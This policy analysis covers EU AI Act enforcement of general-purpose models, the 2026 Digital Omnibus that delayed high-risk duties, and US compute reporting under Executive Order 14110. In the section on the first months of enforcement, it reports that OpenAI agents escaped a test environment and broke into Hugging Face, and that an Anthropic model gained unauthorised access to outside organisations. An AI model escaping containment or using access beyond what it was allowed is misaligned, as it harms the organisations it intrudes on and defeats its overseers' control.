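The joint paper probably overstated what the three governments wanted. Two of the three parties in the German coalition supported the December text, and the French ministries disagreed among themselves. The tiers also let a government accept strict rules for American models and milder ones for its own companies, a preference that a single point on a line cannot represent. The Act also covered much besides models. Bertuzzi reports that the French interior ministry was satisfied with the exceptions for law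 enforcement, so France may have accepted stricter rules on models than it would have in a separate law. Most of the evidence for these explanations predates the final vote, which partly answers Ganghof's complaint about inferring preferences from outcomes. But once the result is known, it is easy to pick whichever explanation fits it.

The events of January 2024 fit the theory more closely. Once Germany left the sceptics, they could no longer block the Act, and France settled for a few assurances that left the main duties intact. The Belgian presidency had already refused to reopen the text when the sceptics were still close to a blocking minority. This was a reasonable gamble if the Belgians believed that the German government preferred this Act to none.

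## The European Commission's powers over thresholds, evaluations and fines

Under the AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, which it set up in 2024. National authorities enforce many of the Act's other rules. Marcelin (2026) calls this division of enforcement a hybrid model in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. The governments and members of Parliament who negotiated the duties on models have much less say in how the Commission applies them.

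### Crossing the threshold

Under Article 52 of the Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the two weeks can begin before training does. The developer may argue in its notification that the model is an exception to the presumption of systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this argument has to rest on what the model can do. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument, and if it finds the evidence too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

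The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The developer must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. The panel cannot force the Commission to act. Under the rules in Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025), the AI Office has two weeks to process an alert and may close it without taking measures.

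Classification brings duties of testing, risk reduction, security and incident reporting, which survived the 2023 negotiations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the large-scale harms of concern, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for the first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's parameters, and ten for a death.

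### Changing the threshold

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes this necessary. It does so by delegated act, a measure that the Commission adopts alone using a power the legislators have delegated to it. It must first consult experts from every member state, but does not need their agreement. Under Article 97, the act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or within six if either extends the period.

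The EU treaties make it hard to object to a change. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, present or not, which means 361 of 720 votes. If 600 members vote and 340 object, Parliament's objection fails. The Council needs a qualified majority, so the objecting governments must represent at least 65% of the EU's population.

A delegated act becomes law if the legislators do nothing, so its opponents, rather than its supporters, have to find allies. Germany, France and Italy, which in 2023 were one small state short of a blocking minority, would need at least a dozen other governments to join them to stop a delegated act. Abstentions, which counted against the AI Act then, would now help the Commission.

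Suppose all EU residents are ranked from laxest to strictest by their government's position, as in the worked example. An ordinary law that tightens the rules needs the support of governments representing the strictest 65%, so the pivotal government is 35% of the way from the lax end. A delegated act survives in the Council as long as governments representing a little over 35% do not object, which moves the pivotal position to 65%. For a change that loosens the rules, the two positions are swapped. The Commission can therefore go considerably further in either direction than it could with a bill, unless 361 members of Parliament vote to object.

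The power covers only the threshold and the criteria for designation, and changing the duties themselves requires a new law. A new threshold has to reflect the state of the art, and the EU's Court of Justice could annul one that did not. Parliament or the Council may revoke the power at any time, but revocation leaves earlier changes in force and, under the treaties, requires the same majority as an objection. The Commission also has to decide to use the power. If it leaves the figure at 10²⁵, the law will drift in the way described earlier.

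### From questions to fines

The Commission has four main powers over developers. The AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, follows how the Commission uses these powers but has no veto.

| Power | What the Commission can do | What the developer can do | The Board's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information** (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | Comply or risk a fine | Receives information |
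| **Evaluation** (Article 92) | Test the model or appoint experts to do so | Question an expert's independence | Gives an opinion first |
| **Measures** (Article 93) | Require compliance or safeguards; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Offer binding commitments | Receives information |
| **Fines** (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Reply to the findings, then go to court | Receives information |

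The power to evaluate models makes up for some of the outside scrutiny that negotiators dropped in 2023. Article 92 allows the AI Office to run its own tests when a developer's answers are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. For these tests, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand the source code, the model's parameters and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators try.

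If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require safeguards under Article 93. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. If the developer offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. A company facing a recall can therefore negotiate by making such an offer.

The 2026 regulation also allows interim measures before formal proceedings begin. In urgent cases, the Commission may keep a model off the market if it appears at first sight that the developer has broken the law. That would make the Commission a veto player over the release itself, the kind of power that *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* recommends. Articles 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures, so a developer that received such an order would probably ask the Court whether a procedural regulation can give the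 Commission this power.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calculates that a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. It also gives a lower ceiling of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 sets one ceiling for every kind of breach. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

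Both the Commission and the Court can therefore stop a fine. The AI Office is a department of the Commission, and the 27 commissioners make the final decision by majority, so an official who wants to fine a developer has to persuade politicians who also deal with trade, industry and defence. The Court can overturn a fine after the Commission has imposed it.

### The code of practice

The AI Office began drafting the code of practice in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and public bodies. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the code. They published three drafts, missed the May 2025 deadline, and delivered the final text on 10 July, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last chapter is limited to systemic-risk models.

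Outside evaluation was again in dispute. The final code commits its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test each systemic-risk model. A developer may skip the outside test if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed through the process, or if the developer searched early enough and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal, because few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, according to Christoph. Even so, the signatories accepted a stronger evaluation mandate than the Act contains.

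Several sides put pressure on the drafters and the Commission. Meta complained in February 2025 that the drafts went beyond the law. In April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that the third draft made the assessment of some risks to fundamental rights and democracy optional. Campaigners at Corporate Europe Observatory complained that model developers got their own workshops with the drafters, while other participants had fewer chances to be heard. A week before the code's publication, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years.

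Mistral then signed the code, as did Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest, especially the part on copyright. This suggests that xAI found safety testing easier to accept than rules on training data. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty.

A company that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did, must still meet its legal duties and show by other means how it does so. Christoph notes that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories more trust and warns other developers to expect more requests for information. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But a signature offers limited protection because, as Marcelin explains in a later briefing, only official technical standards give a developer a legal presumption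 that it complies. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

### The first four months of enforcement

The duties on models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year it held what WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes as technical compliance dialogues. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

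By then, persuasion had not reliably given the Commission access to AI models. Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to its newest model but Anthropic had not done the same. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* says that the Commission sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before they reached an agreement in June 2026.

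The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the questions covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen would not name the recipients, and said some developers had received no questions about safety because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

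Two incidents from the summer gave these questions some urgency. OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Virkkunen disclosed in October that the AI Office had sent both companies information requests. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews. In November the Commission sent both companies further questions, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

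Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this doubt about models that escape from testing. The definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and a developer could argue that a model under test is one of these. But the duty to notify can arise before training has finished, which makes little sense if the Act doesn't apply to a model until its release. The exclusion would also be hard to invoke for a model that customers were already using. If the Court sided with the developers, closing the gap would require a new law, approved by everyone whose consent the original Act needed.

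By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any evaluation, formal proceedings or fine under these powers. In November The Future Society and two other non-profits urged EU leaders to support the next steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. In their letter, which Uuk summarises in a Future of Life Institute newsletter, they also point out that the strictest duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves.

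The AI Office, which has to check those declarations, has more than 140 employees, of whom over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to a reply by Virkkunen in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Pour Demain, one of the non-profits behind the letter, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. Its estimate is likely to be at the high end because it campaigns for strict enforcement, but Christoph also considers the office badly understaffed.

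### One enforcer or 27

Some critics worry that a single enforcer is easier to influence than 27 national ones, and a simple calculation seems to support them. If a company could talk any one regulator out of acting 90% of the time, it would stop all 27 only about 6% of the time (0.9²⁷), assuming they decided independently and each could act alone.

The Commission is also more directly exposed to trade pressure than a national regulator would be, because it negotiates trade with the United States for the whole EU. The Next Web reports that the US government threatened tariffs after the Commission fined Google. The threat may not have been about AI, but the same commissioners would have to approve a fine on OpenAI or Anthropic.

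The EU's experience with data protection weakens the comparison. The General Data Protection Regulation has authorities in all 27 states, but the authority in the state where a company has its main European base normally leads the case. For many large American technology firms, that state is Ireland. These companies therefore had one main regulator to persuade, and could influence which one by choosing where to settle. Christoph attributes slow enforcement to uneven resources and inconsistent practice among the national authorities. As a safeguard, the authorities can jointly overrule the one in charge, whereas the AI Board cannot overrule the Commission. In 2023 the data protection authorities ordered the Irish authority to fine Meta, which led to a penalty of €1.2 billion.

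The Digital Services Act, under which the Commission supervises the largest online platforms itself, is a closer parallel. The Commission opened proceedings against X, Musk's social network, within months of gaining its powers, but did not fine the company until December 2025, two years later. The US government objected loudly to the €120 million fine. The Commission was slow, but a powerful company with political allies in Washington did not stop it. On AI, the Commission has started quickly, sending its first requests for information within three weeks and following them up within three months, although such requests are the step that burdens a developer least.

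A centralised system remains vulnerable to an enforcer that prefers not to act. Companies that build products on a model can complain through a channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), and employees can report their employer in confidence. If a complaint has led to proceedings, the complainant may comment before the Commission closes them. But companies, employees and member states cannot order an evaluation or impose a fine. The Commission's changes to the threshold take effect unless the other institutions object, but if it declines to pursue a developer, no other regulator can use these powers in its place.

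## The 2026 law that delayed parts of the EU AI Act

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, which the 2023 dispute over general-purpose models had hardly touched. Some of these systems are stand-alone and do sensitive tasks listed in an annex to the Act, such as sorting job applicants or assessing students. The rest are embedded in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. For both kinds, companies must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that a system complies before they sell it.

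The 2024 Act set the high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for embedded ones. In the spring of 2026, the status quo therefore differed from the reversion point, which is what would happen without a new agreement. No company yet had to meet the duties, but the first of them would begin in August unless Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council agreed to change the date. This favoured supporters of the original date, who only needed the talks to fail.

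### Why the technical standards were late

The Act describes the high-risk duties in general terms. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without specifying how to measure it. Technical standards supply such details, and the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write them. Once the Commission approves a standard and publishes a reference to it, the authorities presume that a company following it complies with the law. A company may comply without standards, but it must then work out for itself what would satisfy a regulator. Developers of some biometric systems must also hire an outside assessor in that case.

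The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date. In October 2025 their boards agreed to shorten the procedure, hoping to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, which was still too late for August 2026.

Several things slowed the drafting. The request came more than a year before the Act was final, so the drafters had to follow a changing text. Most of them do this work alongside other jobs, and they try to reach consensus. They also could not simply copy existing international standards, because those mostly deal with risks to the organisation using AI, while the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It is unclear how much each contributed to the delay.

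Most members of the drafting committee are experts sent by national standards bodies. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that more than half of the 143 members it could identify worked for companies or consultancies, and about a tenth for civil society. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, can take part but has no vote on the final text.

Companies that wanted a delay therefore employed some of the drafters whose late work justified it. But there is no evidence that anyone slowed the work on purpose, and the drafters also had reasons to want the Act left alone. Their chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said in the spring of 2026 that he hoped for no "structural changes" to the high-risk rules, because these would undo years of preparation (quoted in Casovan, *AI Act Omnibus*).

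In the preamble of the new law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the legislators blame both late standards and member states' delays in setting up national authorities and systems for assessing compliance. These delays gave some governments a second motive for postponement. In comments collected in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland asked the other member states to consider a German suggestion to give states more time to set up their supervision, or a pause before the Commission acted against late states. The Commission could have written "common specifications" to stand in for the missing standards, but had not done so.

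CEN and CENELEC were late with the standards, which persuaded the veto players to agree to a delay. The two bodies were not veto players themselves, because the duties would have begun in August with or without standards.

### The campaign to "stop the clock"

In April 2025 the EU postponed some rules on companies' sustainability reports with a short "stop the clock" law, adopted less than two months after the Commission proposed it. Airbus, Mistral and other European companies borrowed the phrase in a July 2025 letter asking for a similar delay to the AI rules. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause.

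The Commission changed its mind within five months. In September, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose competitiveness report had become a standard reference in Brussels, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. On 18 November, France and Germany jointly asked for a 12-month delay. The Commission proposed the omnibus the next day.

Shortly before the proposal, 127 civil society organisations urged the Commission not to reopen the EU's digital laws. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, later criticised the package as deregulation that would mainly benefit large technology companies. These opponents had little leverage over the date. If the Commission and two of the EU's largest governments wanted a delay, opponents needed a majority in Parliament or a blocking minority in the Council to stop it.

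Industry also wanted more than a delay. In February, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper from the main trade association for digital companies, called for a pause and for moving most rules on AI in regulated products into the laws governing those products. By April the priority was speed, and several associations asked for a swift agreement in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), though with "simplification at its core".

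### Who would decide when the duties began

The Commission's bill tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards. Once the Commission confirmed that adequate standards or other guidance existed, companies would have had six months to comply for stand-alone systems and 12 months for embedded ones. The bill set final start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for embedded ones.

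This would have given the Commission control over the date, and CEN and CENELEC considerable influence on it. A slow committee could have delayed the duties until the final dates without another vote by the legislators. Governments and members of Parliament rejected the idea. Denmark and Ireland wrote in February that they preferred definite dates. *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that the Council and the committees in Parliament chose to make the Commission's final dates fixed.

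The length of the delay was therefore settled before negotiations began. The Council adopted its position on 13 March. Parliament followed on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions, and the first trilogue took place the same day. Most of the remaining disputes were about other changes in the same bill.

| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, March 2026 | Parliament, March 2026 | Final law |
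|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start of high-risk duties** | When standards are ready, with final dates | Fixed dates | Fixed dates | Fixed dates |
| **AI in regulated products** | Mostly unchanged in this bill | Mostly unchanged | Governed by product laws | Machinery moved; others may get relief |
| **Ban on "nudifier" tools** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Extra time to mark AI-generated content** | 6 months | 6 months | 3 months | 4 months |
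| **Registering systems that a company considers not high-risk** | Abolished | Kept, but simpler | Kept, but simpler | Kept, but simpler |
| **Supervision of AI systems built on a company's own model** | AI Office alone | AI Office alone | National authorities could step in | AI Office alone, with exceptions |

### Who wanted industrial AI exempted

Parliament formally demanded the exemption for industry, and most member states opposed it. Press coverage could give the impression that the German government was behind the exemption. Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026), for example, recalled that Chancellor Friedrich Merz had promised at the Hannover trade fair to free industrial AI from the "restrictive framework of AI regulation".

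The dispute concerned Annex I of the Act, which lists product-safety laws in two sections. Section A contained 12 laws, on machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment, medical devices and other goods. AI systems in these products would have to satisfy both the product law and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft. The Commission is supposed to add similar requirements to the rules for those products over time.

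Parliament wanted to move all of Section A into Section B, arguing in its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* that this would prevent overlapping rules. Cyprus, which held the Council's presidency, told the other governments' ambassadors on 17 April that there was "no support in the Council" for such a radical change. Its note, *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (Council of the European Union, 2026), warned that the sectors concerned would largely escape the high-risk rules "in the foreseeable future".

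The Commission's position was less consistent. It opposed the general transfer, according to Casovan, but in December 2025 it had proposed the same move for medical devices in a separate bill. DIGITALEUROPE cited that proposal to argue for exempting comparable sectors. Parliament was divided as well. Michael McNamara, one of its two lead negotiators, saw value in removing overlaps but warned that the change could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying". More than 40 civil society organisations raised the same concern.

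This does not rule out German influence. Merz's party belongs to the centre-right European People's Party group in the European Parliament, as does the other lead negotiator, Arba Kokalari. If Merz lacked support in the Council, he could have pursued the exemption through Parliament instead, a form of venue shifting. That is plausible, but the negotiating documents do not show whether it happened.

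### The collapse and the deal

The deadline gave Parliament a way to press a demand on another subject that the Council would otherwise have refused. In an invented example, the delay is worth 10 points to each institution, and for each product law moved out of the Act, the Council loses 2 points and Parliament gains 1. Without a deadline, the Council agrees to move none. If the delay is at stake, it will accept moving up to four laws, which still leaves it 2 points better off than no deal. Parliament also wants the delay and would accept it without moving any laws. Any number from none to four is therefore possible, and the result depends on who holds out longer.

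The products in dispute were not due to come under the high-risk duties until August 2027. The urgency came from the earlier deadline for stand-alone systems, and Parliament could use it as leverage in the dispute over products only because one bill covered both. A short law that changed only the dates, like the one on sustainability reports, would have removed that leverage. Finland had raised a similar concern in February, when it objected to additions that might push adoption closer to August.

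The presidency first offered Parliament a package of smaller changes, including a narrower definition of the safety components that count as high-risk. It also asked the ambassadors how much further they would go if the package was not enough. The most generous of its four options was to move "some sectoral laws, for example the Machinery Regulation". On 23 April, Table.Media reported that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI. Five days later, the second trilogue broke down after 12 hours, with Parliament still insisting on the exemption.

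Both sides would have suffered if August had arrived without a law. The threat was weakened because a country without a working authority could hardly have enforced the duties. But careful companies would still have had to spend money on complying, and nobody could promise them a later postponement. Casovan told compliance staff that the original date still stood for the time being.

The negotiators tried again on 6 May and reached a deal early the next morning, after nine hours of talks, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. They moved one of the 12 laws, the Machinery Regulation. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety and standards, describes this amendment as presented at short notice, but the presidency had put it in writing 20 days before the deal. On 28 April, Parliament may have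 overestimated what the Council would concede, or both sides may have wanted to show that they had fought for their positions.

Germany had hoped for more but intended to approve the result, according to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026). The European Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Compared with March, 12 more members voted against and 151 more abstained. The abstentions could not block the law because Parliament decides at this stage by a majority of the votes cast for or against. They would have mattered more in the Council, where an abstention has the effect of a vote against.

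The Council adopted the law on 29 June, at a meeting of employment and social affairs ministers, as an item that needed no debate. The Council of the European Union's *Draft minutes* (2026) record no opposition or abstention, although they list six states that voted against or abstained on a farming law the same day. The omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. EU laws normally enter into force 20 days after publication, which would have been 13 August. The legislators shortened this to three days, so the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

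### What each side gained

Parliament obtained the machinery exemption and most of what it wanted on marking AI-generated content. The Council kept the other 11 product laws in Section A. It also preserved the AI Office's exclusive supervision, with certain exceptions, of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This arrangement now also applies when the system and the model come from different firms in the same corporate group. In return, the AI Office must tell national authorities within four months whether it will act on a request from them.

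The Commission secured the delay and wider powers for the AI Office, but lost the power to decide when the duties begin. The legislators also required it to identify, by 2 August 2027, cases where a product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, and to limit the Act's duties there by delegated act. In a statement in the Council of the European Union's *Adoption of the legislative act* (2026), the Commission said it was "deeply concerned" about this date. It feared that a single deadline would prevent it from dealing with overlaps that emerged later.

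DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the outcome for machinery as a major win. It said a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer could save up to €600,000 in the first year, a figure based on a report from an AI industry association and a venture capital firm's institute. DIGITALEUROPE was disappointed that medical devices stayed under both sets of rules, though the Commission's separate proposal for them is still pending.

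Consumer and civil society groups could not prevent the delay, but the broad exemption they had warned about did not pass. Companies must still register systems they have decided are not high-risk, a duty the Commission had wanted to abolish. They may use sensitive personal data to look for bias only where strictly necessary, a condition the Council restored after the Commission proposed to relax it.

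The law also bans AI tools that produce realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and tools that produce child sexual abuse material. The Commission had not proposed this ban. Spain suggested a new ban in the Council, and Agence Europe links the final version to the scandal over xAI's chatbot, Grok. A developer breaks the law if it designs a tool to make such images, or if they are a foreseeable result and it has not taken reasonable precautions. A user breaks it only by using a tool to make the images.

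The ban made it easier for governments that were uneasy about delaying other protections to support the law. In February, Belgium said that the Spanish proposal should not hold up the omnibus. In June, it called the ban a precondition of its support and regretted the extra time for marking AI-generated content. Belgium could not have stopped the law by itself, so its statement shows that the ban helped build consensus, but not that the law depended on it.

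### The dates that now apply

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general start date, including enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models, which the omnibus did not postpone |
| 2 December 2026 | The new bans, and the duty to mark AI-generated content for systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems |
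| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for embedded systems, and equivalent rules for machinery |

Some products will remain exempt long after these dates. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The extra 16 months for stand-alone systems therefore give companies more time to release products that qualify for this exception.

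If the standards are late again, the duties for stand-alone systems will still begin on the fixed date of 2 December 2027 unless another law delays them, as the 2026 law did. The Commission's original plan would have allowed it to wait for the standards, but only until the same date.

For machinery, the reversion point has moved in the opposite direction. Under the original Act, the high-risk duties would have applied to AI in machines unless the legislators changed the law. Now the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028. If it is late, or if Parliament or the Council objects to its text, manufacturers will face only the less detailed rules on AI that the Regulation already contains.

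## Compute reporting in the United States under presidential orders

In Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to make AI developers report their largest training runs. Congress does not vote on executive orders, but a president can order only what the Constitution or an existing law allows. Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to help the government obtain what the military needed from private industry.

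### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the order, in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce secretary 90 days to impose the reporting requirement. It applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security or public health. Developers had to describe their current and planned training runs, say who held the models' parameters, and explain how the parameters were protected from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The order listed the main dangers: help with biological weapons, attacks on software, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

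Section 4.2 mainly required compute reporting and did little to mandate evaluations. Developers had to disclose test results, but the section gave Commerce no power to stop a training run or keep a model off the market.

Developers had to report training runs of at least 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The threshold for reporting a computing cluster was a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of the time, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. Chips in a real training run might average 40% of their maximum speed. At that rate, a cluster at the threshold would reach 10²⁶ operations in 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. A developer with a third as many chips would need about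 three months, and would have to report the training run but not the cluster.

On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, Commerce sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the survey permanent (Federal Register, 2024). Any American company above a threshold would have had to notify the bureau every quarter of relevant activities, without waiting to be contacted. The notice would have covered activities planned for the next six months, so the government could have learned of a training run well before it began. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that stopped training large models would still have had to confirm for seven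 quarters that it had nothing to report.

The rule would also have changed the definition of a large cluster. Biden's order counted only machines in a single data centre, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The bureau dropped the single-location requirement and raised the speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second, which would have added clusters spread over several sites but excluded some with slower connections.

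The requirements would have affected few companies. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds, and that all the new paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year. It conceded that the 10²⁶ threshold was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use". In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) criticised the reliance on compute thresholds.

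The comment period ended on 11 October, 25 days before the presidential election. Biden left office on 20 January 2025 without issuing a final rule.

### Did the Defense Production Act allow it?

Critics said from the start that Biden had no power to require compute reporting. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a technology trade association, predicted that the courts would soon rule that Biden had exceeded his authority. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute argued that Biden was using the Defense Production Act to restrict an industry, although Congress had written it to increase production.

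Mehra (2025) develops this argument from the Act's text and history in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center. The Act defines national defense through a list that includes military and energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Earlier presidents mostly used it to obtain physical goods in an emergency, such as minerals in the 1950s and ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic. Mehra considers reports on AI models too remote from that purpose. She also thinks Trump went too far when he used the Act to keep meat-processing plants open.

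Biden used Title VII of the Act, which lets the president demand information, rather than Title I, which critics usually had in mind. Lawfare explains that Title I contains the Act's main power of compulsion, which lets a president make companies give priority to government contracts. The information clause in Title VII covers whatever reports are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act, and expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Commerce argued that makers of weapons, surveillance equipment and security software were all adopting AI, so the government needed to know which models existed, how reliable they were and how well their developers protected them.

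The government's case was probably stronger for the survey than for the rule. Commerce regularly surveys industries under the same clause and asks about their research, finances and production. But these surveys normally end, while the quarterly reports would have continued as long as a company kept training large models. Mehra's argument is weaker on the order's aims. Some of the aims she quotes, such as labelling AI-generated content, come from general passages elsewhere in the order. The tests named in the reporting section concern weapons and cyberattacks, which are much closer to national defense.

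No court settled the question while the order was in force, so another president could try the same thing. Commerce's power to send surveys comes from the Act and from a 2012 order by President Obama, but Congress must periodically renew most of the Act. Lawfare mentions an extension to September 2026, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill to revise the Act. A new reporting order would therefore be possible only if Congress had kept the power to collect information in force.

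### The campaign for repeal

The order had support from inside and outside the industry. According to the White House (2024), it built on voluntary commitments that Biden and Vice President Harris had obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND, a think tank with large grants for work on AI risks, had played a key part in drafting the order. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, defended the use of emergency powers on national security grounds.

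By January 2024, technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were attacking the reporting duty, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). The activists included Americans for Prosperity, part of the Koch brothers' political network. The group's foundation called the use of the Act "a troubling imposition of regulatory overreach". The Washington Times (2024) reported that a House oversight committee examined the order in March and divided over whether it was legal.

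The committee could embarrass the administration but could not repeal the order, and Biden could have vetoed any bill that did. The opponents' better option was to persuade the next president to repeal it, and they succeeded. Republicans promised repeal in their July 2024 platform, and Trump made the same promise.

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump kept his promise to revoke Biden's AI order. The revoking order, the Federal Register's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), begins with complaints about diversity programmes and border policy. It cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, by Trump's count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Congress did not vote on the revocation, but was informed of it in a letter it received on 17 March, which appears in the White House's *House Document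 119-28* (2025).

### Quick to adopt, quick to remove

Biden's order lasted 448 days. A statute would probably have lasted longer, but he would have had trouble getting one because Republicans controlled the House and he would have needed 60 votes in the Senate.

The scale from the worked example shows how much protection against repeal Biden gave up by using an executive order. Compulsory reporting is at 4 on the scale, and no duties is at 0. If Congress had put the duty in a statute, Trump would have needed the House and 60 senators to abolish it. Suppose the 60th senator, counting from the lax end, preferred 3. She would have refused, because 3 is closer to 4 than to 0. She would have accepted a weaker duty, but only one above 2. Because the duty was in an executive order, Biden could adopt it and Trump could remove it without her vote.

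If Commerce had finished its rule, the reporting duty would have been somewhat harder to remove, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider comments before it repeals a regulation, which can take a year or more. But Commerce could have stopped enforcing the rule in the meantime, and Congress has a fast procedure for cancelling recent regulations by simple majority, with the president's signature.

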